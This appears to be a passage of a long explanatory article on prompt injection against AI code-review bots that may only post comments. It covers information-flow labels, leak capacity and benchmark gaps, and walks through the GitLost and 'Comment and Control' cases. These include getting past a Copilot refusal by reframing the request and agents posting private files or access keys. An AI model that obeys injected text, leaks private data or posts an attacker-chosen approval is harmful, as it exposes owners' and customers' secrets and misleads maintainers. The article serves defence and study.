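# Prompt injection through the text an agent is allowed to write

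## What a review agent reads, what it may write, and what an attacker controls

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text where a large language model will read it, and the text causes the software built around the model to do something its operator never asked for. Operators usually respond by blocking the software from deleting files, running programs or contacting outside servers. Those restrictions help, but most useful systems still have to write something, and the attacker can use that text to influence the people who read it.

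Automated code review is a good place to study that remaining risk. A review bot reads code changes proposed by strangers, sometimes has access to material those strangers cannot see, and in the most cautious set-up is allowed only to post a comment.

### Agents, tools and pull requests

An agent is a language model that reads material and calls tools to carry out a task. A tool is a function that software makes available to the model, such as one that opens a file, searches a codebase or posts a comment. To call a tool, the model writes a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The surrounding software, not the model, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input so that the model can continue.

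The surrounding software controls which tools exist, so if the operator leaves out the tool for merging code, nothing the agent reads can add it. But the model fills in the details of every call, including the text of any comment it posts. A permitted write channel is any output that the operator authorises the agent to produce, such as a review comment, a label or a verdict.

Software projects keep their files, with a full history of changes, in a repository. Anyone can read a public repository on a hosting site such as GitHub, and on most of them anyone with an account can propose a change by opening a pull request. The pull request contains the code change itself, called the diff, which shows the lines to add and remove. It also contains the pull request metadata, meaning the title, the description, the commit messages (short notes the author attaches to each step of the work) and the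 discussion. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project, reads all this and either merges the change into the project or rejects it. The metadata is useful because a diff often leaves the reason for a change unclear.

Much of the routine checking is automated. A workflow is a file that tells the hosting site which jobs to run when something happens in the repository, such as a new pull request. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions, which ran 3.26 billion times in September 2026, according to Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*. Each job runs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. Microsoft explains that the runner may receive the repository's contents, the pull request metadata, and passwords and access keys. GitHub designed the system for predictable jobs like running tests. A review agent runs on the same system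 but chooses its next step based on the text it reads.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) describes a working example from strapi, an open-source content management system. When somebody opens a pull request or marks one as ready for review, a runner starts, copies the repository and launches Anthropic's Claude Code with a prompt from the project's developers to review code quality and security. The agent posts its results as comments on the pull request. Other projects install a specialised review service, such as CodeRabbit, which also starts when a pull request opens.

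Review agents tend to read well beyond the change itself. Copilot, GitHub's own reviewer, explores the rest of the repository, follows links to other pull requests and issues (bug reports or requests that users file on the project's page), and can reuse what it learned in earlier reviews. In the newest version, three to eight AI reviewers examine the change independently, and the software combines their findings into one review (Help Net Security, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, 2026).

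AI review of pull requests is now ordinary practice. GitHub, which sells Copilot, reports in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site as of early 2026, and that over 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every pull request. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) used public event data to attribute about 4.1 million review events to AI products between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. They found an AI review on 8.8% of the pull requests that AI agents had written. That share leaves out reviewers without a recognisable signature and covers only pull requests written by agents, so it does not contradict GitHub's figure.

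When an AI review arrived, the median wait for the first one was 1.2 minutes if the author and reviewer were different products, and 4.7 minutes if they were the same. At that speed, a bot can easily read a newcomer's text and reply to it before any maintainer opens the page.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives hostile instructions to the agent through its main input, as a chatbot user might. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker tries to change what the agent does or says by placing text in material the agent reads while working for somebody else. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists issues, pull requests, code comments and project documentation among the places where an attacker can put such text. A review bot mostly faces indirect injection, because it works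 for the maintainers who set it up and the attacker only supplies the material under review.

A program can send a database a command and a customer's name separately, so the database never treats the name as part of the command, whatever characters the customer typed. Language models have no equivalent separation. Before each response, the surrounding software joins the operator's instructions, the pull request and the results of earlier tool calls into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model works with, and the same network processes all of it. Maloyan and Namiot trace the vulnerability to this mixing of instructions and data.

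The software can add markers to show where the operator's part ends and the stranger's begins. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions the highest priority and material from tools the lowest. Maloyan and Namiot conclude that such training reduces attacks without eliminating them. A trained model may follow this ranking in nearly every case and still fail on some wording that nobody tested.

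Code review is also difficult because a good reviewer should act on some of the requests in the text it reads. If a description says that a deleted check has moved to another file, the reviewer should look there. A contributor may ask for particular attention to one function. Some files exist only to instruct agents. Since June 2026, Copilot's reviewer has taken guidance from a file named AGENTS.md in the repository's top folder (GitHub, 2026). Telling the bot to ignore every request in the repository would therefore make it a worse reviewer. It has to judge which requests are legitimate, and it must rely largely on other text to do so.

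Maintainers also cannot count on spotting a hostile passage themselves. Microsoft's researchers found injection attempts in public repositories, including one in a part of an issue that web browsers do not display. A person looking at the page would have seen an ordinary issue, but the model received the raw text, including the hidden part.

### A bot that may only comment

The running example is invented, though real products have all of its parts. A company publishes a client library, the code its customers install, in a public repository and keeps its server code in a private one. It sets up a review bot on the public repository. For each pull request, the bot reads the title, description, commit messages, code change and discussion, and any issue the discussion links to. The bot can also read the private repository, because a change to the client can break something on the server and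 the company wants to know before release.

The bot has a single write tool, which posts a comment on the pull request. It cannot merge code, run commands or reach the internet.

| Material | Who can write it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The bot's instructions | The company | The company, and everyone if they sit in the public repository |
| The pull request, its metadata and linked issues | Anyone with an account on the hosting site | Everyone |
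| Code already in the public repository | The company, including outside work it has merged | Everyone |
| The private repository | The company's developers | The company's developers and the bot |
| The review comment | The bot | Everyone |

On paper this is a careful design. Microsoft describes more advanced configurations in which the same agent can modify files, create commits or open pull requests of its own, and this bot can do none of that. But text that anyone can write and text that only the company may read end up in the same model input, and the comment that comes out goes on a public page. (Information-flow control, a family of protections, works by labelling data for secrecy and trust, roughly the two right-hand columns.)

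The attacker is a stranger with an ordinary account on the hosting site and no role in the project. They can open a pull request or an issue and join the discussion. They cannot see the private repository or edit the bot's instructions, and they can influence the model only through the text it reads. They don't need a stolen password or a flaw in the hosting site's software. Maloyan and Namiot rank attackers in three levels, and this one, the "content injector", is the lowest. Attackers at the next level can also publish tools for agents to use, and those at the highest level can tamper with network traffic as well.

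Attackers do have some advantages. Microsoft points out that a public repository's workflow files are also public, so anyone can see how the project has configured its agent. A specialised service like CodeRabbit keeps some of its settings in a web interface, which presumably reveals less. The bot starts automatically, so the attacker does not have to persuade a person to do anything, and its reply appears on a page the attacker can already read.

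GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes the security design of the company's own agent workflows, assumes that an agent will try to "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions". The review bot's only legitimate channel is the comment.

### Two harms

The first harm is private data leaving in the comment. Suppose that a pull request changes how quickly the client library retries a failed request, and the bot posts this:

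> The new retry interval looks too short. The server allows Halden Bank 40 requests a minute, so this would lock them out.

The remark is on topic and may well be correct, but it makes public a customer's name and limit that came from the private repository. The bot has broken confidentiality, the property that private data does not reach people who may not see it, using only the tool it had permission to use. A bot could post the same sentence by mistake, but injection lets a stranger choose what the bot looks for. GitHub lists comments among the public places where a manipulated agent could put secrets. Microsoft found that, before Anthropic fixed the flaw in May 2026, an attacker could have extracted an access key from Claude Code's GitHub integration, with a comment as one possible route.

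The second harm is a comment whose content the attacker has chosen. Here a pull request removes the check that stops one user from opening another user's files, and the bot posts this:

> I went through the changes to file access. The permission checks still work and I found no security problems.

This is a failure of integrity, the property that untrusted sources do not determine what ought to be trustworthy. No private data has left the company, but maintainers will take the comment as their own bot's assessment when whoever opened the pull request determined the result. Cutting off the bot's access to the private repository would prevent the first harm but not this one, because this one doesn't involve that repository. The attacker may not need to give an instruction, since a reassuring description of the change can shift the bot's judgement, an effect that Alexopoulos and colleagues study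 as "framing". The attacker's chosen content can also be something other than a verdict. GitHub's engineers also worry about agents that post objectionable links or flood maintainers with pointless issues.

A maintainer who finds the missing permission check after a false all-clear would have little reason, from the comment alone, to suspect an attack, because review bots often miss bugs even when no one is attacking them. Help Net Security reports that in GitHub's own tests, the most thorough of Copilot's three settings caught an estimated 67% of issues and the lightest caught 57%. Even in the most accurate setting, a quarter of the comments did not point to a real issue.

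## Why blocking actions does not remove the attacker's influence

The company in the running example has removed every tool except the one that posts a comment, so a stranger's text cannot make the bot delete a branch or send a file to an outside server. But the model still writes the comment's wording, and it does so after reading the pull request.

The bot has to read the pull request to write a useful review. A change that deletes a permission check, for example, should get a different comment from one that fixes a typo. The attacker writes the pull request, so the comment depends on what the attacker wrote, however few tools the bot has.

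### A bot that nobody could influence

Security researchers call complete freedom from influence noninterference, a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer set out in 1982. The classical test, as *AgentSecBench* (2026) puts it, is whether "variation in a protected input can affect an observable output". For integrity, the input in question is the stranger's text and the output is the comment. Write review(t, u) for the comment that the bot produces from trusted material t and untrusted material u. Noninterference then requires

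review(t, u₁) = review(t, u₂)

for every t and every pair of pull requests u₁ and u₂. (A language model's output varies from run to run, so for a real bot the two sides would be the probabilities of each possible comment.)

Let u₁ be a pull request that removes the permission check, and u₂ the same pull request with the check left in. A bot that satisfies the equation posts the same comment on both. This holds for any two pull requests, so the bot posts one fixed comment on all of them, such as "Thanks, a maintainer will take a look." No attacker could influence that bot, but it would not be reviewing the pull requests.

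For confidentiality, by contrast, the protected input is the private repository, and a bot that never opens it satisfies noninterference. The company would lose its early warnings about server problems, but it would still get reviews. If the bot does read private files, the strict property again becomes unworkable. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call it "too restrictive" for agents because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible write after the agent has used a tool that may read secret data. They settle for a weaker guarantee, which stops an agent from passing secret data directly into a public output but not from revealing something through its choice of actions. For example, if the review bot commented only when a change would break the server, a stranger who saw a comment would learn something about the server.

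Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, also finds noninterference too strong a goal, and instead compares each agent with a reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitoring software, but its model never obeys untrusted content. An agent counts as relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks, so the definition tolerates whatever influence the task itself requires.

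Dongol proves that, under stated conditions, an agent meets this standard if the software permanently removes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. That could suit an agent that finishes its important work before opening email from strangers. The review bot has to read the pull request before it can comment, so this measure would prevent it from commenting at all. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) extends the approach to integrity and reports that integrity can fail even when the agent's answer is only text.

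*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) defines a property closer to what a maintainer would want. An agent has "judgment integrity" if changes to the untrusted data that are irrelevant to the task never alter its decision. One of the paper's examples is an agent that reviews academic papers. For the bot, judgment integrity would mean that the verdict may change when the code changes, but not when the contributor adds a flattering description. The paper also points out that an attacker can manipulate a judgment without getting the agent to mistake data for a command. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have to base its decision on the data.

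The bot can't easily tell which text is "irrelevant". If a contributor says that a deleted check has moved to another file, the bot has to investigate whether that is true before it knows whether the remark is highly relevant or misleading. Separate software can't simply remove the irrelevant parts beforehand, because identifying them is most of what a reviewer does. Judgment integrity is therefore more useful as a standard for testing a bot than as a rule that software can enforce. In practice, the most a company can do is limit the attacker's influence by controlling which secrets the bot can access, how much information its output can contain and which decisions depend on it.

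### Labels for secrecy and trust

To limit the attacker's influence, the software around the model has to track where data came from. Information-flow control does this with labels, a method that goes back to a model Dorothy Denning published in 1976. In the simplest version, every piece of data has a confidentiality label, which is either public or private, and an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted.

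Data derived from several sources takes the most restrictive label in each category, so one private source makes the result private, and one untrusted source makes it untrusted. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write this rule as ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y, where z is data derived from x and y, and ⊔, the "join", gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both ℓ_x and ℓ_y.

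The rule is deliberately cautious and applies even if the private file had no effect on the model's output. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), separating the contributions of different sources inside a model is an open research challenge. Until somebody solves it, it is safest to assume that everything the model read influenced everything it wrote.

For the running example, suppose that the bot's instructions sit in the public repository. The labels are then as follows.

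| Data | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The bot's instructions | Public | Trusted |
| The pull request, its metadata and linked issues | Public | Untrusted |
| Code already in the public repository | Public | Trusted |
| The private repository | Private | Trusted |
| The review comment, derived from all of these | Private | Untrusted |

The comment gets the worst label in both columns, "private" from the company's server code and "untrusted" from the stranger's text, although no single input has both. Yet everyone can read the comment and maintainers rely on it, so it should be public and trusted.

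A finer version of the scheme replaces the two-way labels with lists of people. Costa and colleagues label data with the people who may read it and, to track integrity, everyone who could have written it. Data derived from several sources may be read only by people allowed to read all of them, and its list of possible writers includes those of every source. Under these labels, only the company's developers and the bot may read the comment, but anyone with an account on the hosting site may have influenced it.

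Kolluri and colleagues check tool calls against two policies, and the comment fails both. The "permitted flow" policy lets data out only if every recipient may read it, and the public may not read the private repository. The "trusted action" policy requires that the decision to call the tool come from a trusted context, but by the time the bot comments, its context contains a stranger's text. If the company cut off access to the private repository, the comment would contain only public data and pass the first policy, but it would still be untrusted and fail the second.

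These labels are also the same for every pull request, because they depend on what the bot read and not on whether anyone meant harm. If a newcomer submits an honest spelling correction, the bot's comment is labeled private and untrusted, as it would be for an attack. Software that enforced both policies without exception would block every comment, and the company would again have the silent bot.

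### Exceptions, and who makes them

The company has to make exceptions to get any reviews. These exceptions are called declassification, the deliberate, limited release of data labelled private. For example, the company might let the bot tell the public whether a proposed retry interval works with the server, yes or no, but release nothing else from the private repository.

Endorsement is a deliberate decision to treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. For example, a maintainer endorses code by merging a pull request. The table can label the code in the company's public repository trusted, even though outsiders wrote some of it, because a maintainer accepted their code.

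Neither step alters the data. If a maintainer merges code with a hidden flaw, the code still contains the flaw under its new label. But somebody has now taken responsibility for the decision, and other people can examine it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes declassification as a way to make exceptions to noninterference "explicit and auditable", and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that these relaxations are what reviewers of such a system must examine.

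It also matters who makes the exception. Suppose the model decides during a review that a customer's request limit is fine to publish. It has already read the pull request by then, so the stranger may have influenced that decision. The principle of robust declassification rules this out by requiring the decision to release data to come from a trusted context, such as a rule the company wrote in advance.

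The agent that Kolluri and colleagues built can ask its user to endorse a piece of untrusted data before reading it. In their example, an email contains a ten-item to-do list. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve each of the ten actions. Endorsing the email once replaces those ten approvals.

This doesn't carry over well to code review. The review is meant to help a maintainer decide whether to trust a pull request, so a maintainer who could already vouch for it would have little need of the bot. Kolluri and colleagues left general declassification out of their agent. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends so heavily on the situation that a person should approve each outgoing call instead. On a busy public repository, a maintainer would then have to check every comment against the private code before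 it appeared, and a review that now takes a minute or two would wait until somebody was free.

### How much a comment can carry

Quantitative information-flow control is a standard way to measure how wide an exception is for secrets. It counts the bits that an output could reveal, rather than only checking whether it reveals anything. An output with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits each time the bot runs.

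Suppose the company replaces the free comment with a form. The bot picks one of 2 verdicts, one of 10 categories of problem, and a line number from 1 to 500. There are 2 × 10 × 500 = 10,000 ways to fill in the form, so each form can carry at most log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. If the private repository contains a 128-bit access key, an attacker who controls every field still needs at least ten runs to extract the whole key, since 128 / 13.3 ≈ 9.6.

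A free-text comment can carry far more information. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, each character carries 6 bits, so a 1,000-character comment carries up to 6,000 bits, enough for 46 such keys in a single run.

These figures are ceilings, and a real bot might leak much less because the model resists or makes copying mistakes. But they count only the contents of the output. Whether a comment appears at all, and how long it takes, can also carry information, and Costa and colleagues leave timing outside their model. The ceiling also applies to each run separately. A stranger can open ten pull requests, and AI reviews usually arrive so quickly that ten in a row might take less than an hour. (Fixed forms as a protection come up under "Limiting and checking what the agent writes".)

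How much the form helps also depends on the secret. An access key is long and random, but many facts a company wants to keep secret are short. Revealing which of 1,000 known firms is a customer takes about 10 bits, which easily fit in one form. Confirming that Halden Bank is a customer takes one bit.

Counting bits can be misleading when assessing integrity. Replacing the free comment with the form cuts the capacity for leaks by a factor of about 450, but it barely hinders an attacker who wants a false approval. The form still includes the two-valued verdict field, and its single bit is enough to turn "reject" into "approve". The damage from a wrong verdict depends on what people do with it, not on the number of bits.

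Costa and colleagues use capacity to protect integrity as well as secrecy. Their agent, FIDES, can pass untrusted text to an isolated model that must answer in a fixed format, and a policy may then allow a yes-or-no answer to guide an important action. This is a sound defence against hijacking because, as they argue, a yes or no is very unlikely to carry an injected instruction and so should not be able to redirect the agent's later steps.

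But one of their own worked examples shows how an attacker could use the remaining bit. A user asks the agent to book a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The isolated model reads the untrusted ratings and reviews, the main model sees only the value "true", and the agent makes the reservation. An attacker who could change that value from "false" to "true" could get the hotel booked without injecting any instructions into the main model. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that most information-flow mechanisms tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run. That tolerance is reasonable when protecting a 128-bit key, but an attacker who controls one bit can decide an entire yes-or-no approval.

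### What attack scores leave out

Most published success rates for prompt injection measure how often the agent took an unauthorised action. This is useful for an assistant with access to a bank account, but of little use for a bot whose only action is already authorised.

A recent example, *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), places a second model between an agent and its tools. Before each tool call runs, the second model checks whether the tool fits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user named. It never receives the raw outside text, so instructions hidden there cannot reach it directly. The paper's threat model describes an adversary who wants the agent to execute "an unauthorized tool call", and Ying and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent carries out the injected task.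 In their tests of indirect injection, the strongest attack succeeded 45.14% of the time against an unprotected agent running on GPT-4o, and 0.69% of the time with AgentVisor.

The false all-clear from the running example would probably pass all three checks. Posting comments is the bot's role, the maintainers asked for a review, and the comment is going to the right pull request. The second model has not read the code change, so it could not tell that the permission check had disappeared. It sees the text of the comment, so it might well stop one that names a customer. If an agent replied in plain text without calling a tool, AgentVisor would have nothing to check.

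Ying and colleagues took their tests of indirect injection from AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers still use widely. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs ordinary user requests with attacker goals in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments, for a total of 629 security test cases. It reports how often the agent completes the user's request with no attack present, how often it does so under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker reaches the goal. The paper describes that last measure as the agent executing "the malicious actions".

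AgentDojo can score attacks on what the agent writes, because its scoring function receives the model's written output as well as the state of the environment before and after the attack. At least one goal in the travel environment is purely textual: the agent must tell the user that a certain place is gorgeous and worth a visit. But most of the published examples are actions, such as transferring money, forwarding a security code or booking an expensive hotel. The original benchmark pairs each travel attack with 20 user requests, so one textual goal accounts for 20 of the 629 cases, or about 3%.

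Later evaluations that use AgentDojo can leave out attacks that only change the agent's text. When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, they removed attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful but that they did not consider real injections. Some were calls that the software had blocked, and some were harmless actions that the policy allowed. Others only changed the agent's text, and Costa and colleagues write that they "do not protect against such attacks". The recount showed no successful attacks against any design that enforced their policies.

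They acknowledge this, and their result of zero is valid for the attacks it covers. They also note that the software could display the untrusted label next to the text, or block such text by accepting only material from trusted sources, though blocking might make the agent much less useful. A review bot restricted this way could not use the pull request at all. By default, they treat replies to the user as inconsequential, which suits an assistant that answers one person in private. A review comment, however, is public and is partly meant to influence what the project merges.

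In an early study, Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence in which the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads anything untrusted. The defence reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%, but they warned that it fails when the tools for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack, which was true of 17% of their cases. This is always true of the review bot, because its only tool is the one it needs for its task. The researchers also warned that stricter isolation would still fail if the attacker only wanted to alter a result, for example by putting text in a hotel listing that makes the agent recommend that hotel every time.

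Newer work still concentrates on actions. Kolluri and colleagues use AgentDojo to count how many tasks an agent completes and how often it needs a person's approval for an action that breaks policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* aims to block prohibited actions and data flows at the point where the agent touches protected resources. This approach would cover the leaked customer name, but it is harder to apply to the false all-clear, because the bot has permission to comment and no protected data has left the company.

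An attack success rate near zero is good evidence that an agent will not send money to a stranger, but the agent's code reviews could still be unsound. To measure the attacker's influence on the reviews, testers have to run the agent on the same code changes with and without the attacker's text and count how often the verdict differs.

### Whether text is harmless until somebody acts on it

A maintainer might object that a comment cannot merge anything, because a person still has to accept the change and is responsible for checking it.

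The objection fails for the leaked customer name. The harm is complete once the attacker reads the comment, even if nobody acts on it, and deleting the comment afterwards does not undo it. The objection would hold only if everyone who can read the comment could already read everything the bot had read, as with a bot that has no access to private material.

The argument is stronger for the false all-clear, because the missing permission check endangers nobody until a maintainer merges the change. Suppose the maintainers strictly follow a rule that the bot may raise problems but its approvals are ignored, so they read every change as carefully as they did before they installed it. An attacker who gets the bot to approve a bad change then leaves the project no worse off than it was without a bot. Displaying the untrusted label beside the comment, as Costa and colleagues suggest, could help maintainers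 follow this rule.

However, the rule works only if no other software acts on the comment automatically and the maintainers stay just as careful after reading a reassuring review. How well people manage to stay careful is an empirical question. A stranger can also join the discussion on somebody else's pull request and try to make the bot raise false problems, which the maintainers would have to look into. The main drawback is that the rule gives up much of the time the bot was supposed to save. If the company lets a favourable comment shorten the human review, a stranger who can influence the comment can also influence what the company merges.

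## How private data leaves through a comment

An attacker can make the review bot leak private data only when three conditions hold together:

- the agent reads text that the attacker wrote;
- the agent can reach private data;
- somebody who may not see that data can read the agent's output.

The software developer Simon Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Microsoft recommends a similar test, the "Agents Rule of Two", to people who configure agents. It lets a workflow have any two of the capabilities but never all three. Microsoft's version is slightly broader because it counts changing something as well as communicating with outsiders, but the two versions are equivalent for a bot that posts public comments.

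Agents on GitHub can easily meet all three conditions without anyone planning it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) sorts these agents into four kinds: those that triage issues, review code, run inside test workflows, or write code. All four kinds commonly hold a GitHub access token, and any account can trigger many of these agents, for example by opening an issue.

An agent can also be given access to private data by accident. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on automated workflows, describes a review workflow built on OpenAI's Codex in which an earlier step had left an access token in the working copy of the repository. The agent had permission to read files there, so it could read the token, though the operator may not have realized that it could. A single setting prevents this by stopping the earlier step from storing the token.

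### The path through the running example

Suppose the stranger who proposed the new retry interval wants to know which customers have special request limits. They write the description so that the server's limits seem relevant to the review, and the model uses its file-reading tool to read the server's configuration.

The hosting site lets the bot read that file because the bot has permission. It does not check the attacker's permissions, because the request came from the bot. The model then writes the comment that mentions Halden Bank's limit, and the site posts it because the bot also has permission to comment on this pull request.

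Both permission checks gave the correct answer. An ordinary permission system records who may read a file and who may post a comment, but not whether the file's contents may go into the comment. Computer scientists call a program in the bot's position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who has less.

Some operators try to prevent such leaks with instructions. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) quotes a review workflow in which the agent may consider a contributor's status in the project but must not reveal it in the public comment. The company could likewise tell its bot to use the private repository for checking but never mention what it found there.

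In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models follow such a rule. They gave each model an invented customer profile with an age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked it to write a tool call for a product offer. A trusted policy restricted the use of the profile, while an untrusted memo claimed that the offer required those details. The researchers ran 120 sessions, one for each combination of five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models, six levels of pressure in the memo and four levels of strictness in the policy.

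The models disclosed protected details in 60 sessions. The disclosure rate fell from 66.7% under the weakest policy to 26.7% under the strictest. Under the strictest policy, the three Claude configurations still disclosed protected details in 8 of 18 sessions, while the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed none.

Dong and colleagues ran only 30 sessions at each policy level, and they collected the proposed tool calls without sending any data. But their set-up resembles the review bot more closely than most tests do. The model has legitimate access to the private data and uses the right tool for the task, and only what it writes in the tool call is wrong. On this evidence, an instruction to keep server details private would prevent some leaks, but the company could not count on it to prevent them all.

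### GitLost: a leak that needed only a comment

On 6 July 2026 the security company Noma Security published an attack it named GitLost. It targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets a team describe a job in ordinary language and have an agent, running on Claude or Copilot, carry it out inside GitHub Actions. GitHub (2026) had released the feature as a public preview on 11 June.

*GitLost*, by Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, lists the settings of the workflow he attacked. The workflow started whenever an issue was assigned. Its agent read the issue's title and body, could post a comment in reply, and had read access to other repositories in the same organisation, both public and private. This is very nearly the bot in the running example, except that it works on issues instead of pull requests.

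Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a follow-up from a sales executive who had just met a customer. The issue asked, among other things, for the contents of README files, the introductory pages that most repositories have. An automation assigned the issue, and the assignment started the workflow. The agent fetched the READMEs of the public repository and a private one, then posted both in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the researchers also targeted a third repository, which was public and had no README.

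According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), Copilot refused the request when it was made on its own, and Noma got past the refusal by making the request look like part of a task already under way. Levi found the working version by trying variations, as he expects an attacker would. Refusals therefore slow the attack, but a stranger who can open one issue can usually open more and keep trying.

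GitHub's other precautions, running these agents in an isolated container and putting their internet access behind a firewall, could not have helped much in GitLost. The private file came from GitHub and the comment went back to GitHub, so the attacker didn't need an outside server. The comment was the only write the leak required, and the workflow's owner had authorised the agent to comment. This makes GitLost the clearest known case for judging what a comment-only agent can leak.

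Noma demonstrated the attack on its own repositories, and no GitHub customer is known to have lost data this way. A README is also among the less sensitive files in most private repositories. But the agent had access to more than README files, and a comment can hold far more than a customer's name, as calculated earlier.

An attacker needs an ordinary GitHub account to open an issue, so Levi's claim that the attacker needs no credentials is a little too strong. In this workflow, a maintainer or an automated process must also assign the issue before the agent reads it. Levi says Noma's tests also worked with other triggers, but GitHub has not publicly confirmed this.

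GitHub has said little about GitLost. Noma reported the problem to GitHub before publishing, and GitHub knew publication was coming. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. GitHub had not fixed the code or added the note Noma proposed for the documentation, which would have warned teams about sharing access keys between repositories. The "critical" severity rating is Noma's own.

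Expert Insights instead describes a misconfigured workflow with too many permissions, and points out that GitHub's guidance already recommended giving agents as few as possible. That is a fair point, because an agent restricted to the public repository would have had nothing private to post. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* documents a setting that lets a workflow's owner restrict the agent to a single repository. But the company in the running example deliberately gave its bot access to the private repository, and removing that access would end the warnings about server problems.

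More than a year earlier, in May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had demonstrated a similar leak. They planted text in a public issue and got a developer's assistant to disclose information about the developer's private repositories in a pull request it opened. The assistant used GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) attributes the finding to their company, Invariant Labs, and warns developers to be careful when they ask an assistant to look at public issues. GitLost worked without a developer asking for anything, and it needed a smaller permission.

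*GitInject* reports a similar result from academic tests of Cline, another coding agent. The testers filed an issue disguised as a routine diagnostic request, and Cline replied in public with a list of the owner's private repositories. The reply exposed only the repositories' names, but a name can reveal an unannounced product or a customer. Cline ran a command to get the list, so it had more tools than the review bot.

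### Comment and Control: what commands added

On 15 April 2026, about three months before GitLost, the security researcher Aonan Guan published a group of attacks he calls "Comment and Control". He worked on some of them with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his post. The attacks extracted access keys from three products. Leaking keys is more serious than leaking a README, but these agents also had much more power than a bot that can only comment.

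Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied the pull request's title directly into the model's prompt, put no limits on the model's tools and ran in a process that held the workflow's keys. Guan put instructions in a title, and the agent ran commands that revealed an Anthropic key and a GitHub token. The software posted both in a comment on the pull request, presented as a security finding. They also appeared in the workflow's log, which Guan expects few maintainers would check.

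Anthropic rated the problem 9.4 out of 10, or "critical", on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for severity. The company blocked one command that Guan had used and expanded the security advice in its documentation. It also told him that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

Google's Gemini CLI Action works on issues, and Guan and his colleagues used an issue title and a series of comments to make the agent post its own Gemini key in public. Google accepted the report and paid a $1,337 reward, but Guan's post doesn't include a severity rating from Google. In an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said Google had responded by adding protective text to the agent's instructions without changing its tools.

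GitHub's Copilot agent writes code and opens pull requests. GitHub had protected it by filtering sensitive values out of the environment where it runs commands, scanning its work for secrets and restricting its internet access. Guan got past all three. He hid his instructions in a part of an issue that the web page does not display, so a maintainer would see a harmless request and assign it to Copilot. The agent then used a command to collect four credentials and put them in a file in a new pull request.

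GitHub first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan sent more evidence, GitHub reopened it and paid him $500. GitHub now describes the problem as an architectural limitation and says it is exploring ways to restrict the exposure. Guan's post includes no severity score from GitHub either.

Guan describes a single pattern in which an agent reads untrusted text, runs commands and sends credentials out through GitHub. It helps to consider running commands and posting comments separately when judging a bot that can only comment.

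The commands gave the agents access to the keys. In the Claude and Copilot attacks, the keys were in the environment of running processes and not in any file of the repository. A bot that can open only repository files could not have found them there. (Guan's post has less detail on how the Gemini agent obtained its key.)

The comment was only a channel for leaking the keys, and in the Copilot attack the keys leaked through a commit instead. If Anthropic had removed the agent's ability to comment, the keys would still have reached the log. Without the ability to run commands, the agent could still have posted a comment, but it could have included only what its other tools could read.

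Comment and Control shows that an access key can leave in an ordinary review comment once it is in the model's input, but it does not show that the review bot would leak one. GitLost is the better guide to what the bot would leak, because the private data in that case was somewhere the agent had permission to read.

GitHub Actions also limits the pull request attack because, by default, it does not give a workflow's secrets to pull requests from forks. Outsiders usually prepare their changes in a fork, which is a personal copy of the repository. Guan notes that some projects do give these pull requests access to the secrets.

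All three vendors confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek. Guan says the attack on Anthropic's product would still work in principle with different text, because the agent still has more tools than a security review needs. However, he had not attempted a full bypass after the fix.

### Reading a file can be enough

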